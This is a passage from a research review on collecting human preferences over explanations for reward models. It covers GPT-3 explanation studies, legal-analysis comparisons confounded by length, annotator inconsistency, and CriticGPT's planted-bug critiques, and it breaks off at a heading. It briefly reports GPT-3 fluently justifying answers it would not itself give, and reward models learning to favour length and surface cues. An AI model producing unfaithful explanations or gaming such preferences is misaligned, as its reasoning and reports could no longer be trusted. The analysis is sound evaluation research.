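Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 explain the reference answer (the "gold label") for every item, rather than an answer it chose itself. In pilot studies, they had found it hard not to mark down an explanation when they disagreed with the model's answer. Earlier studies avoided this problem by using only items that the model answered correctly, but such items may be easier to explain, which would make the explanations look better than they are. The researchers also hid the other options from annotators and told them to pretend that the gold label was correct even if they disagreed.

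This control keeps annotators from choosing an explanation because of the answer it supports, and the sample includes hard items. The control also reduces the influence of annotators' own views of the answer, which is useful because explanations can change those views. When Palta and colleagues showed people an argument against the correct answer to a CommonsenseQA question, that answer's average plausibility rating fell by 1.08 points on a five-point scale.

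But the control has drawbacks. Some reference answers are doubtful, and annotators can't record this. One question asks what people sometimes do when they find a good deal, and the reference answer is "fight each other". The researchers' own model explanation mentions sales such as Black Friday, where limited stock can lead to altercations. This defends an odd answer fairly well, and labels collected under this rule reward explanations for doing that. Hiding the other options also puts ECQA at a disadvantage, because its explanations partly argue against answers that the annotator can't see.

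The control also leaves out whether GPT-3 would have given the answer it explains. When GPT-3 answered the questions itself, it got only 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA items and 46% of the NLI items right. Crowdworkers found its explanations of the reference answer about equally acceptable whether or not it had got the item right. On a scale from -1 to 1, the average rating in CommonsenseQA was 0.5 for both groups. In NLI, the average was slightly higher for items GPT-3 got wrong (0.1) than for items it got right (-0.1).

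More specific questions did show a difference in CommonsenseQA. For items that GPT-3 got wrong, its explanations scored lower on factuality (0.7 against 0.9) and on support for the answer (0.3 against 0.7). An overall judgement can evidently hide a difference that shows up in answers to narrower questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that the explanations were not faithful enough for real use. For the items it got wrong, GPT-3 was justifying an answer it would not have given.

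### The result depended on the prompt

The researchers ran the comparison twice. The worked examples in GPT-3's prompt used explanations from the crowdsourced datasets the first time and explanations the researchers had carefully written themselves the second time.

| Human explanations | Examples in the prompt | Human preferred | Tie | GPT-3 preferred | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowdworkers' | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 0.5 |
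| CoS-E | Researchers' | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | Crowdworkers' | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% | 0.2 |
| ECQA | Researchers' | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 0.4 |
| e-SNLI | Crowdworkers' | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% | 0.3 |
| e-SNLI | Researchers' | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 0.2 |

With better examples in its prompt, GPT-3 went from clearly losing to ECQA's explanations to drawing with them, and it lost by less on e-SNLI. Its large win over CoS-E mostly reflects how weak many of the CoS-E explanations are. Whether people prefer the model's explanations therefore depends on which human explanations they are compared with and on who wrote the prompt.

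The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the same scale as kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). In the last row, alpha is 0.2. If the three responses are treated as unordered categories, two annotators gave the same response to roughly 54% of those pairs, compared with 42% expected by chance. An average over 750 judgements can still be informative, but one annotator's choice is a poor predictor of another's.

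Even these figures may overstate agreement in the raw data. The researchers discarded the work of annotators who were unreasonably fast or whose removal substantially improved alpha, and had others redo the items. This removes careless workers, but it could also remove careful ones with unusual standards.

### What crowdworkers find acceptable

A comparison doesn't show why an annotator preferred one explanation, and Wiegreffe and colleagues worried that annotators might just be choosing the more grammatical text. In a separate study, crowdworkers rated explanations one at a time on seven attributes, including overall acceptability. The researchers then measured the rank correlation between acceptability and each of the other six attributes. This correlation is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

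| Attribute | Question behind it | Correlation with acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Is the statement grammatical? | 0.31 |
| Generality | Can its truth be judged without more information? | 0.25 |
| Support | Is its new information relevant to justifying the answer? | 0.22 |
| Factuality | Is it true? | 0.17 |
| Amount of information | Does it contain enough to justify the answer? | 0.16 |
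| New information | Does it add anything to the question and answer? | 0.05 |

Grammar has the highest correlation, even though annotators were told to ignore minor mistakes in the acceptability task. Support and factuality, the attributes closest to soundness, have weaker correlations, and no question covered whether the steps of an explanation follow from each other. None of the correlations is strong, and even grammar accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in rank.

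The order may not be reliable. The ratings cover GPT-3's explanations together with those from all three human datasets, and CoS-E scores very badly on both grammar (-0.3) and acceptability (-0.9), which probably inflates the correlation for grammar. The researchers collected the acceptability ratings in a separate run, so some correlations may link different people's answers, which would weaken them. Crowdworkers also rated each explanation on its own, and the researchers did not test which attributes predicted the choices between two explanations.

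### From choosing to accepting

The better of two explanations may still be bad. When GPT-3 chose the most probable next word at each step, all three annotators accepted its explanation for only 46.3% of CommonsenseQA items and 31.5% of NLI items. The researchers then had it write four more explanations per item, with some randomness in the choice of words. These were worse on average, and all three annotators accepted only 25.1% of them for CommonsenseQA and 11.3% for NLI. But 79.5% of CommonsenseQA items and 51.2% of NLI items had at least one unanimously accepted explanation among the five.

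Much of this rise comes from having five tries. If each candidate's chance of acceptance were independent of the others', the share for CommonsenseQA would be about 83%. Still, a developer who can identify the good candidates can get much better explanations without changing the model.

The researchers trained a filter to identify them. For each task, they collected yes-or-no labels on about 1,000 training and validation items, with five explanations per item and three annotators per explanation. Annotators saw all five explanations at once and ticked the acceptable ones, which took 35 to 39 seconds in the first round. They were instructed to accept an explanation if part of it was acceptable and sufficient, even if another part was nonsensical or rambling, so an accepted explanation could contain a false step.

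The filter was a 3-billion-parameter language model that learned to predict these labels from the question, the reference answer and the explanation. It served much the same purpose as a reward model, but it learned from judgments of individual explanations instead of preference pairs. GPT-3 itself was not trained further, so the study tests whether labels can train a useful scorer, but not what happens when a model is trained to get high scores from it.

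The next table shows how often each method picked an explanation that all three annotators accepted.

| How the explanation was picked from the five | CommonsenseQA | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| Filter that saw only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| GPT-3's own probability for the text | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |

The filter given only the explanation was a check for surface cues. Without the question and answer, it had to rely on features of the text itself. The full filter did clearly better, which Wiegreffe and colleagues took as evidence that it related the explanation to the item. But the restricted version achieved more than half of the full filter's gain over random choice on CommonsenseQA, and about two thirds on NLI. Not all of this comes from surface cues, since a reader can often tell that a statement is false without seeing the question.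 Even so, a large part of what the filter learned about acceptability did not depend on the item.

The filter changed the explanations in ways the correlations did not predict. Across the 156 CommonsenseQA items where it replaced GPT-3's original explanation, new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7, even though this attribute had the weakest correlation. Support for the answer rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Grammar, which had the strongest correlation, fell from 1.0 to 0.8, and factuality fell slightly, from 0.8 to 0.7. Perhaps this is because nearly all of GPT-3's original explanations were grammatical, so annotators had to choose between its candidates by content. Correlations measured on one mix of texts seem to be a poor guide to what selection will change in another.

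In a final round of comparisons, annotators preferred the filtered explanations to ECQA's 70.1% of the time, up from 45.7%. Alpha was 0.05, so the annotators preferred GPT-3's explanations overall but hardly agreed on which pairs were exceptions.

### Annotators differ in stable ways

More recent work on NLI suggests that part of the low agreement comes from lasting differences between people rather than careless clicking. Much of this work uses *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset built from 500 items chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. Four annotators picked their own labels, with no reference answer, and explained each one. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations anonymously, including their own. Annotators accepted 88.6% of their own explanations, and 82.8% of explanations were accepted by at least two of the other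 three annotators.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these judgements to estimate what acceptance depends on. Acceptance varied most between judges (a standard deviation of 1.08 in log-odds), slightly less between items (0.97), and hardly at all between writers (0.13). For a typical item, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 76% of explanations, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept about 97%. The estimate is rough because there were only four judges.

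An annotator's strictness, like other differences in how people use rating scales, largely cancels out when they compare two explanations, but it directly affects their yes-or-no labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues partly checked for this by having new crowdworkers relabel the NLI test items. The filter's success rate fell only from 38.7% to 35.0%, roughly in line with the drop in the share of items for which the new group unanimously accepted at least one explanation.

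Comparing explanations does not remove a judge's preference for certain kinds of explanation. Chew and colleagues found that some judges consistently accepted particular writers' explanations more than others (a standard deviation of 0.48), even after accounting for how strict each judge was.

People who write explanations have habits in the kind of reasoning they use. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts NLI explanations by kind of reasoning, to study cases where people agree on a label but explain it differently. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied its categories to individual annotators. One crowdworker made inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others who labelled the same items did so in 20% and 16%. Even when four annotators all chose the same label, two of their explanations fell into the same category only 62% of the time in one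 dataset and 76% in the other.

These habits are hard to see in a single explanation. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to tell which of the four VariErr annotators had written a label and its explanation. The classifier was right about 57% of the time from one example (guessing would give 25%) and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 examples.

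They then used DPO to train models to imitate one annotator at a time. The chosen text was that annotator's explanation, and the rejected text was another annotator's explanation of the same item with the same label. DPO made the imitation somewhat more recognisable than fine-tuning on the target annotator's writing alone. Another language model matched single outputs to one of the four annotators, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 32.8% for one of the two models tested. For explanations from a second task, judging whether two questions are paraphrases, its matching accuracy rose from 51.2% to 56.0%.

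Both explanations in these pairs are valid answers from competent people, so "rejected" does not mean worse. The DPO loss nevertheless treats them just as it would a sound explanation and a flawed one. Ordinary preference data could contain the same signal by accident if a few annotators supply most of the labels and each favours a certain style. Fourteen people supplied all the training and validation labels for Wiegreffe and colleagues' NLI filter. Chen and colleagues studied how people write, but did not test whether annotators also prefer explanations that resemble their own.

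## Attorneys choose between legal analyses, and how repeatable such choices are

Legal analyses can run to several pages and take training to judge, unlike the explanations in Wiegreffe and colleagues' study, which were a sentence or two long and covered facts that most adults know. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising US lawyers judge legal analyses both by choosing between pairs and by scoring single texts against a rubric. The lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. Eleven worked at two large firms and took part through their firms' pro bono programmes. The other 40 came through the data company Snorkel AI, which typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour.

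The 30 tasks come from a private collection that former big-firm lawyers wrote for Harvey, a legal AI company. Some call for something close to an explanation, such as an analysis of which claims remain after a court's order, or an account of when a set of warrants expires. Others call for a closing checklist, an email to a client or a redrafted clause. Even in the analyses, lawyers judge coverage, format and usefulness to the client as well as reasoning. The study is about evaluation, and the team did not train a model on the labels.

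Legal work rarely has an answer key, and court outcomes are a poor substitute because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. The team therefore created its own quality ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote every text and was told to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. It wrote 50 versions for each task and level. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience considered the differences realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred excellent texts to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good texts to intermediate ones in 67 of 100. Some other methods, such as using models of different sizes, produced clearer differences in quality, but the team didn't want the choices to be trivial.

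None of the six dimensions measures legal accuracy. "Precision" means engaging with the exact wording of a document. An intermediate text is less thorough but has no planted error, so a lawyer can pick the higher level without having spotted an unsound argument.

For each task, a lawyer received one text per level and either scored all three against the task's rubric or compared them in all three pairs. The method alternated from task to task, and lawyers could skip tasks outside their field. Comparisons had no tie option, and the team told lawyers to go with a slight preference even if the choice felt like a coin toss. The team also told them that most evaluations did not require reading the source documents in full. The lawyers made 1,530 choices and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

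| Measure | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often single comparisons favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rubric, the middle row compares the scores that one lawyer gave to two texts and counts equal scores as half.

### Why one gap looks so much larger than the other

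Pairwise choice did better on both measures of recovery, but its advantage looks very large in rank correlation and modest in win rate. This is because the team combined all the lawyers' judgments on a task into a single order of the three levels before calculating the rank correlation, which removes much of the random error. Each task has about 17 choices for each pair of levels. If each choice independently favours the higher level 66.9% of the time, the majority will favour it about 93% of the time. The real figures are close to this, with pooled choices putting good above intermediate in 93% of tasks, excellent above good in 83%, and excellent above intermediate in 97%.

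A correlation over three ranks is also very coarse. Without ties, it can only be 1 (the right order), 0.5 (two neighbouring levels swapped), −0.5 or −1. A modest advantage in each choice is therefore enough to give most tasks a perfect score after pooling. The rubric scores favoured the higher level only 54.2% of the time, so pooling had a much smaller advantage to amplify. More scores would not necessarily help, because their average would converge on the order the rubric rewards, which may differ from the intended one.

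For a developer who collects one label per pair, 66.9% is the more relevant figure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a score gap of about 0.70. A reward model also pools choices across many pairs, but pooling strengthens any tendency the choices share, including a shared mistake.

The rubrics had between 2 and 26 criteria per task, and a single criterion rarely separated the levels. When the team compared two texts on one criterion, both received the same points about three quarters of the time. The higher-level text received more points in 13% to 14% of comparisons and fewer in 10% to 12%. The criteria were on topic, as 80% of those in five rubrics that the team checked concerned one of the six dimensions, usually completeness. But a criterion that awards a point for mentioning an issue can't separate two texts that both mention it, however differently they handle it. Yang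 and colleagues accept that other rubrics might do better, and they point out that rubric scores help show why one text is better, which a choice alone does not.

The advantage of choosing may not extend to simpler ways of scoring. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students in computer science judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies twice, once by rating each reply from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two. Students agreed with each other on which reply was better to almost the same degree in both formats, with a kappa of 0.38 from the ratings and 0.40 from the choices. The same student's ratings and choice gave the same result (one reply, the other, or no preference) only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved "no preference" in one of the formats, and contradictions about which reply was better made up about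 12% of cases. These students had very general instructions and no intended order to recover, so the two studies don't directly conflict. But the legal result may be due more to that study's particular rubrics than to judging texts one at a time.

### What the lawyers agreed on

On average, a lawyer agreed with the majority of the other lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task 66.2% of the time. This figure measures agreement about levels rather than specific texts, because each level had 50 versions and two lawyers almost never saw the same pair (the data contain only three overlaps).

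The agreement figure also adds little to the win rate. The majority nearly always favoured the higher level, so siding with the majority nearly always meant picking the higher level. Pairs of lawyers who judged the same task and levels agreed 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected if each had independently picked the higher level 66.9% of the time. The lawyers therefore shared a general preference for the higher level, but there is no sign that they also shared views about particular tasks. How often two lawyers would agree on the same two texts is unknown.

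More experienced lawyers followed the intended order less often. Those with up to seven years in practice picked the higher level about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for those with 20 years or more. The groups are small, with only seven lawyers in the most senior one. Senior lawyers may have taken less care, valued something that the six dimensions miss, or been less impressed by length.

### Reversing which text is longer

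Recovering the intended order is weak evidence of legal judgment, because the higher-level text was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Excellent texts were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. Always choosing the longer text would have recovered the order better than the lawyers did, and better than Claude Opus 4.8, which picked the higher level 89.0% of the time.

The speed of the choices is also a reason for caution. The median choice took under two minutes, but in half of the pairs the texts differed in length by about 600 words or more, and reading just the extra words would take over two minutes at an ordinary pace. Each text appeared in two comparisons, so lawyers did not have to read everything anew each time, but the median still suggests a good deal of skimming. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved may come from shortcuts such as favouring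 the longer text.

To test the role of length, the team brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs they had seen before. The excellent text in each pair stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the weaker text that was longer than the excellent one by as much as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent text had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had about 1,400. The excellent text won 70.3% of these comparisons before the change and 43.7% after it.

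The team used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference depended on length:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Here $L$ is the advantage from being longer and $Q$ the advantage from everything else. $L$ is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 for $Q$. Length accounts for about 66% of the excellent texts' original 20.3-point advantage over chance. If the texts were equally long, the excellent one would win about 57% of the time. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

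The model assumes that being longer helps a text as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the weaker text changed only its length. The second assumption is doubtful, because a language model that has to write twice as many words will probably add further arguments, exceptions and caveats, some of which may be useful. Yang and colleagues argue that length and quality may be linked in law, where good work often means covering edge cases and fine distinctions. The lawyers who preferred the longer intermediate text may have been right.

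In the original comparisons, lawyers' preference for the higher-level text barely grew with the difference in length, which fits poorly with this defence. That text won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences in length and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. If extra words usually added value, lawyers should have favoured the longer text more strongly when the difference was large. They may have responded to which text was longer and paid little attention to how much longer it was. Settling this would require checking whether the added passages were correct and relevant, which the study did not do.

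The team's method of creating quality levels has other limits. All six dimensions rise and fall together, whereas a real memo can be thorough but unclear. The team also generated texts that were stronger on some dimensions than others, but no lawyers judged them. On these texts, GPT-5.4 again followed the intended order more often when choosing (58%) than when scoring against a rubric (45%). Prompts can also create differences in style that a reader notices without considering the legal analysis. A statistical model that used only surface features, such as word counts, sentence length and the number of headings, predicted lawyers' choices on unseen tasks with a score of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

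A model trained on these choices would probably write longer analyses. Without a further check on soundness, the data can't show whether its arguments would also be better.

### Would the same person choose the same way again?

The lawyers never judged exactly the same pair twice. In the length test they judged nearly the same pair again, but one of the two texts had changed. Ordinary inconsistency doesn't explain the drop from 70.3% to 43.7%, because it would have affected the first round of choices just as much.

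*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions. The chatbot had used stored personal information for only one reply in each pair. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| Strength of the original preference | Same reply preferred again |
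|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The other 32% were not all reversals, because the scale also included "about the same". With so few people and pairs, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

Under a simple model, a repeat rate of 68% means that a single label would match a person's underlying leaning 80% of the time. Suppose that people lean towards one reply in each pair and follow that leaning with probability $p$ each time. Ignoring ties, two choices then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8.

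The team responded by using only strong preferences to fit and test its models of what people prefer. That probably removes some noise, but not necessarily the influence of surface cues, because people might repeat a preference for headings very reliably. In a model fitted to the strong preferences, the number of headings and the length of the reply had the two largest weights.

These people were judging replies about their own lives, so there was usually no right answer, and no one else could have judged better. Choices between two explanations of a legal or physical question might be more repeatable, because the explanations can be checked, or less repeatable if checking them is too much work.

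#### Answers without opinions behind them

Survey researchers have studied inconsistent answers since at least 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers to the same political questions at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues use the term non-attitude for an answer from someone who has no view, but who may want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. A view formed on the spot is a constructed preference, which still carries some information because it reflects considerations that matter to the person.

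The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, while constructed preferences call for a better question. They propose several checks:

- Show the same item again in a later session. Unstable answers suggest non-attitudes.
- Reword the item without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, the preference was probably constructed from the wording.
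- Change the order of presentation, to catch people who settle for the first acceptable option.
- Compare a person's answers across different items that involve the same value.

They applied the first two to existing datasets. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which one person gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors in carrying out the task, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful requests are, 16.7% of ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of the same request.

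These are single ratings about values and harm, not choices between explanations. The analysis also included the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in preference data. The classification seems to depend partly on content. It counted all the inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges as non-attitudes, on the grounds that such exchanges give people nothing to have a preference about.

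Ghafouri and colleagues find that people who pass attention checks still give inconsistent answers, so carelessness, a common explanation, does not fully account for the inconsistency. Nor does it simply average out as random noise would. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, so averaging over everyone shifts the result.

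The lawyers' instructions allowed non-attitudes to be recorded as preferences. A lawyer who saw no difference and followed the advice about the coin toss produced a label that looks like a considered judgment. Constructed preferences seem a bigger risk for long analyses, because lawyers have plenty to judge and can't weigh it all at once. A lawyer who happens to start with a clear summary table may choose differently from one who starts with the weakest argument.

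Both checks would be easy to adapt to explanations. A developer could repeat a small share of the pairs a week later with the sides swapped. They could also rewrite one explanation in plainer or more polished prose without changing any of its steps. If the choice changes with the prose, the label mostly reflects surface cues. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeated items is informative, though how small it can be is an open question. Repetition alone would not reveal a consistent preference for longer texts.

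#### When the annotator's condition changes

Choices can also vary because the annotator is tired or under strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe this by making the scores in the Bradley-Terry model depend on the annotator's state $s$:

$$\bar{p}(\text{A beats B}) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma(r_{A,s} - r_{B,s})\big]$$

The reward model learns only the average of the choices people made in different states, such as fresh or exhausted. Suppose a lawyer picks the sounder of two analyses 80% of the time when fresh and 50% of the time when exhausted. If half the labels come from each state, the sounder analysis wins 65% of the comparisons, and no one can tell from the labels that the lawyer can reach 80%.

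Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are more concerned about shifts that affect many annotators in the same direction, for instance because they share deadlines or move between ranking replies and reviewing disturbing content. These annotators would agree with each other, so quality checks based on agreement would keep their labels. A repeat test would also miss the shift if both sessions took place under the same conditions.

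This is still a hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain among annotators concerns content moderation and safety labelling, and much less covers people who rank replies. Datasets often include the time of each label but rarely the annotator's workload or breaks. A developer who wants to test whether an annotator's state affects their preferences over explanations would need to record those details from the start.

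### Two studies of paired reasoning traces

In two recent projects, annotators chose the better of two reasoning traces (a model's written steps towards an answer). Pairs of annotators agreed no more often than chance in one project and almost perfectly in the other.

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Long Listening Thoughts*, generated reasoning traces about sound clips. In a short trace, the model might conclude from splashes and screams that a fairground ride is a log flume. A longer version keeps the short trace and adds a passage in which the model checks or reconsiders what it heard. Twelve graduate students listened to the clips and judged the traces in pairs, with two students assigned to each pair.

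*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the board game Avalon, in which two of five players secretly work against the rest. A language model played an investigator and wrote down how suspicious each player was and why, based on votes, the results of each round and what the players said. It did this with two prompting methods, and two annotators compared the outputs for 100 game situations.

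| | Kim and colleagues | Saad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The two traces | A short trace, and the same trace with a continuation | Traces from two prompting methods |
| Conclusions | Both reach the correct answer, which annotators see | Can differ in whom they suspect, and annotators don't know who is guilty |
| Position | Continuation always on the right | Each method first in half of the pairs |
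| Checks on each trace before the choice | Invented sounds, signs of copying from a written description, valid reasoning | Cited evidence, proportionate suspicion, appropriate depth, coherent conclusion |
| Pairs | Up to 48 | 100 |
| Same choice | 50% | 97% |
| Kappa | −0.09 | 0.94 |

The students preferred the continuation 65% of the time, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree on about 55% of pairs. The observed agreement was 50%, which makes kappa negative. With so few pairs, that figure is compatible with chance and also with slight agreement, so it doesn't show that the students systematically disagreed. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to how subjective it is to judge overall quality, and treat the 65% as a general tendency rather than a consensus.

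Their instructions probably contributed. Students had to choose the better reasoning overall, considering its match to the audio, level of detail and quality of reasoning. These criteria can conflict. The continuation added detail, but students flagged invented sounds in 19% of the longer traces, compared with 13% of the short ones. Students could reasonably make opposite choices if one cared most about detail and the other about accuracy.

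The details don't quite support the conclusion that explicit criteria produce agreement. Kim and colleagues' students also answered specific questions about each trace before choosing. The question about valid reasoning gave them little basis for a choice, because they judged the reasoning valid in 96% of the short traces and 99% of the longer ones. Students flagged invented sounds more often, but the two who judged a trace seldom both did. At least one flagged invented sounds in 26% of cases, and both did in only 5%. Saad and colleagues' criteria often failed to separate the traces too. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same 100 pairs and passed both traces on all four criteria in 79 of them. The two annotators still chose the same trace in 76 of those 79.

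The materials may matter more than the instructions. Each Avalon trace gives a level of suspicion for every player, which a reader can compare with the record of the game. If one trace strongly suspects a player and the other barely does, the evidence may clearly favour one of them. The sound traces are harder to choose between. Both reach the right answer and one contains all of the other, so the choice is mainly about whether the extra checking was worth reading. Pairs of explanations that defend the same answer, as in the boat item, are closer to this harder case, although the boat pair does contain a definite error.

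High agreement can also come from a shared reaction to style, and the two prompting methods may well produce recognisably different prose. But the annotators can't simply have preferred one method, because they matched the model judge's choices on 96 and 97 of the 100 sampled pairs, and across the whole dataset the judge chose the more favoured method's traces only about two thirds of the time. There is also some evidence that the annotators' choices followed accuracy. In the 79 pairs where both traces passed every criterion, the judge knew the players' true roles and had instructions to pick the trace closer to the truth. The annotators agreed with the judge on 77 and 78 of these pairs without knowing the roles.

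The studies differ in too many ways to say how much each difference contributed. Saad and colleagues also used the same two annotators throughout, and these two may have come to apply the criteria the same way, while Kim and colleagues drew their pairs from a group of twelve. A more informative experiment would keep the annotators and criteria fixed and vary only whether the two traces reach the same conclusion.

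Neither team trained a model on these human choices. Kim and colleagues built their DPO pairs by preferring traces that reach the correct answer over those that don't. They also tried adding 20,000 pairs that preferred a short correct trace over its longer version, the same comparison on which their students had failed to agree. In single training runs, accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points on one test of audio reasoning and fell by 1.3 and 1.0 points on two others.

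## Judging explanations with part of the answer in hand

The graduate students who compared reasoning traces about sound clips knew the right answer to every question, but pairs of them agreed on which trace was better no more often than chance. In 2024, OpenAI had annotators compare explanations of what was wrong with a piece of code. Each annotator already knew part of the answer because they had inserted at least one bug in the code themselves.

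In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used these judgments to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code written by ChatGPT. Its critiques quote passages of the code and explain the problem with each. The models are long out of date, but the study covers every step from collecting human judgments of explanations to training a model on them with RLHF.

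### How contractors planted bugs and judged critiques

The annotators were contractors who also labelled ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. For each item, a contractor worked through four steps:

1. Edit ChatGPT's answer to a coding question so that it contains a subtle bug.
2. Run a model critic on the edited code three times, and check that it misses the bug at least once.
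3. Describe the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
4. Rate four critiques of the edited code side by side. Three come from models, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug.

The team did not strictly enforce the second step, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for model critics and the researchers to find.

Take an invented item in which ChatGPT has written a Python function that averages a list of marks. The contractor changes the loop so that it skips the last mark. The contractor hasn't noticed that the original function already crashed when the list was empty. The four critiques might look like this:

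| Critique | Planted bug | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Named | Wrongly claims that decimal marks cause an error |
| Model 2 | Missed | Points out the crash on an empty list |
| Model 3 | Missed | Suggests a clearer variable name |
| Contractor's own | Named | None |

Knowing about the planted bug gives the contractor part of the answer, so they can tell at once that the first and last critiques found a real fault and the other two missed it. In the earlier arithmetic, $d$ was the chance that an annotator spots a flaw in an explanation. When the flaw is failing to mention the planted bug, $d$ should be close to 1. It may be no higher than before for the false claim about decimals or the crash on an empty list, because the contractor has to check both unaided. A hurried contractor could mistake the crash for an invention.

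### Six ratings, one of which trained the reward model

Contractors rated each critique from 1 to 7 on six questions: whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the other three.

McAleese and colleagues use an example to explain why they ask separate questions. One critique correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while another contains only two minor quibbles and nothing false. Reasonable programmers could prefer either. Separate ratings let a developer see whether people prefer a new critic because it finds more bugs, because it invents fewer, or for some other reason such as style.

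The team ranked the critiques of each item by their overall ratings and trained the reward model on those rankings. It used the other ratings only to evaluate the critics. The team told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, but each contractor still decided how much an invented problem should count against a critique that also found a real one. If contractors tended to be lenient about invented problems when a critique named the planted bug, the reward model would learn to score such critiques leniently too. The team also trained the reward model on as much ordinary ChatGPT preference data as it could include.

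The fourth critique introduced another bias, because contractors typically rated their own critique higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or more comprehensive. Every item with a planted bug included one of these critiques, so the error consistently leans in one direction and would not average out with more labels. Its effect on the trained critic is hard to predict. The contractors' critiques averaged 126 tokens, against 310 for the models' critiques of the same code, and covered only the planted bugs. Inflated ratings might therefore have trained the reward model to favour short critiques focused on one serious fault. For the evaluation, the team ensured that nobody rated their own work.

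### Agreement with and without a known bug

Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique caught the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or invented a problem. Their agreement about which of two critiques they preferred was low on ordinary ChatGPT code that an earlier annotator had rated poorly, where they had no description of a bug. It was significantly higher on code with a planted bug and a description of it.

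The second comparison does not isolate the effect of the description, because the code differed as well. Planted bugs were more severe on average than bugs annotators had caught in ordinary use, and a critique that misses a severe bug may look worse even to someone who has to find the bug without a description. A cleaner test would show two groups the same critiques of the same code and give only one group the description.

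The team also trained critics only on comparisons between critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4, imitating the contractors' evaluation, scored them instead of humans. McAleese and colleagues suspect that low agreement between contractors produced a worse reward model, but there are other possible causes. Many unmodified answers contain no severe bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches less about finding bugs. The token counts also imply that about 7,300 of the roughly 13,000 answers in the dataset had planted bugs, so excluding those may have left too little training data.

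On natural bugs, contractors preferred critiques from CriticGPT, trained with the full procedure, to human-written ones 63% of the time. They also preferred them to critiques from ChatGPT prompted to review code, by about the same margin. On planted bugs, they preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human critics were contractors from the same pool, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human critics' weaker results mainly to making fewer comments, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

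### Catching more bugs by making more claims

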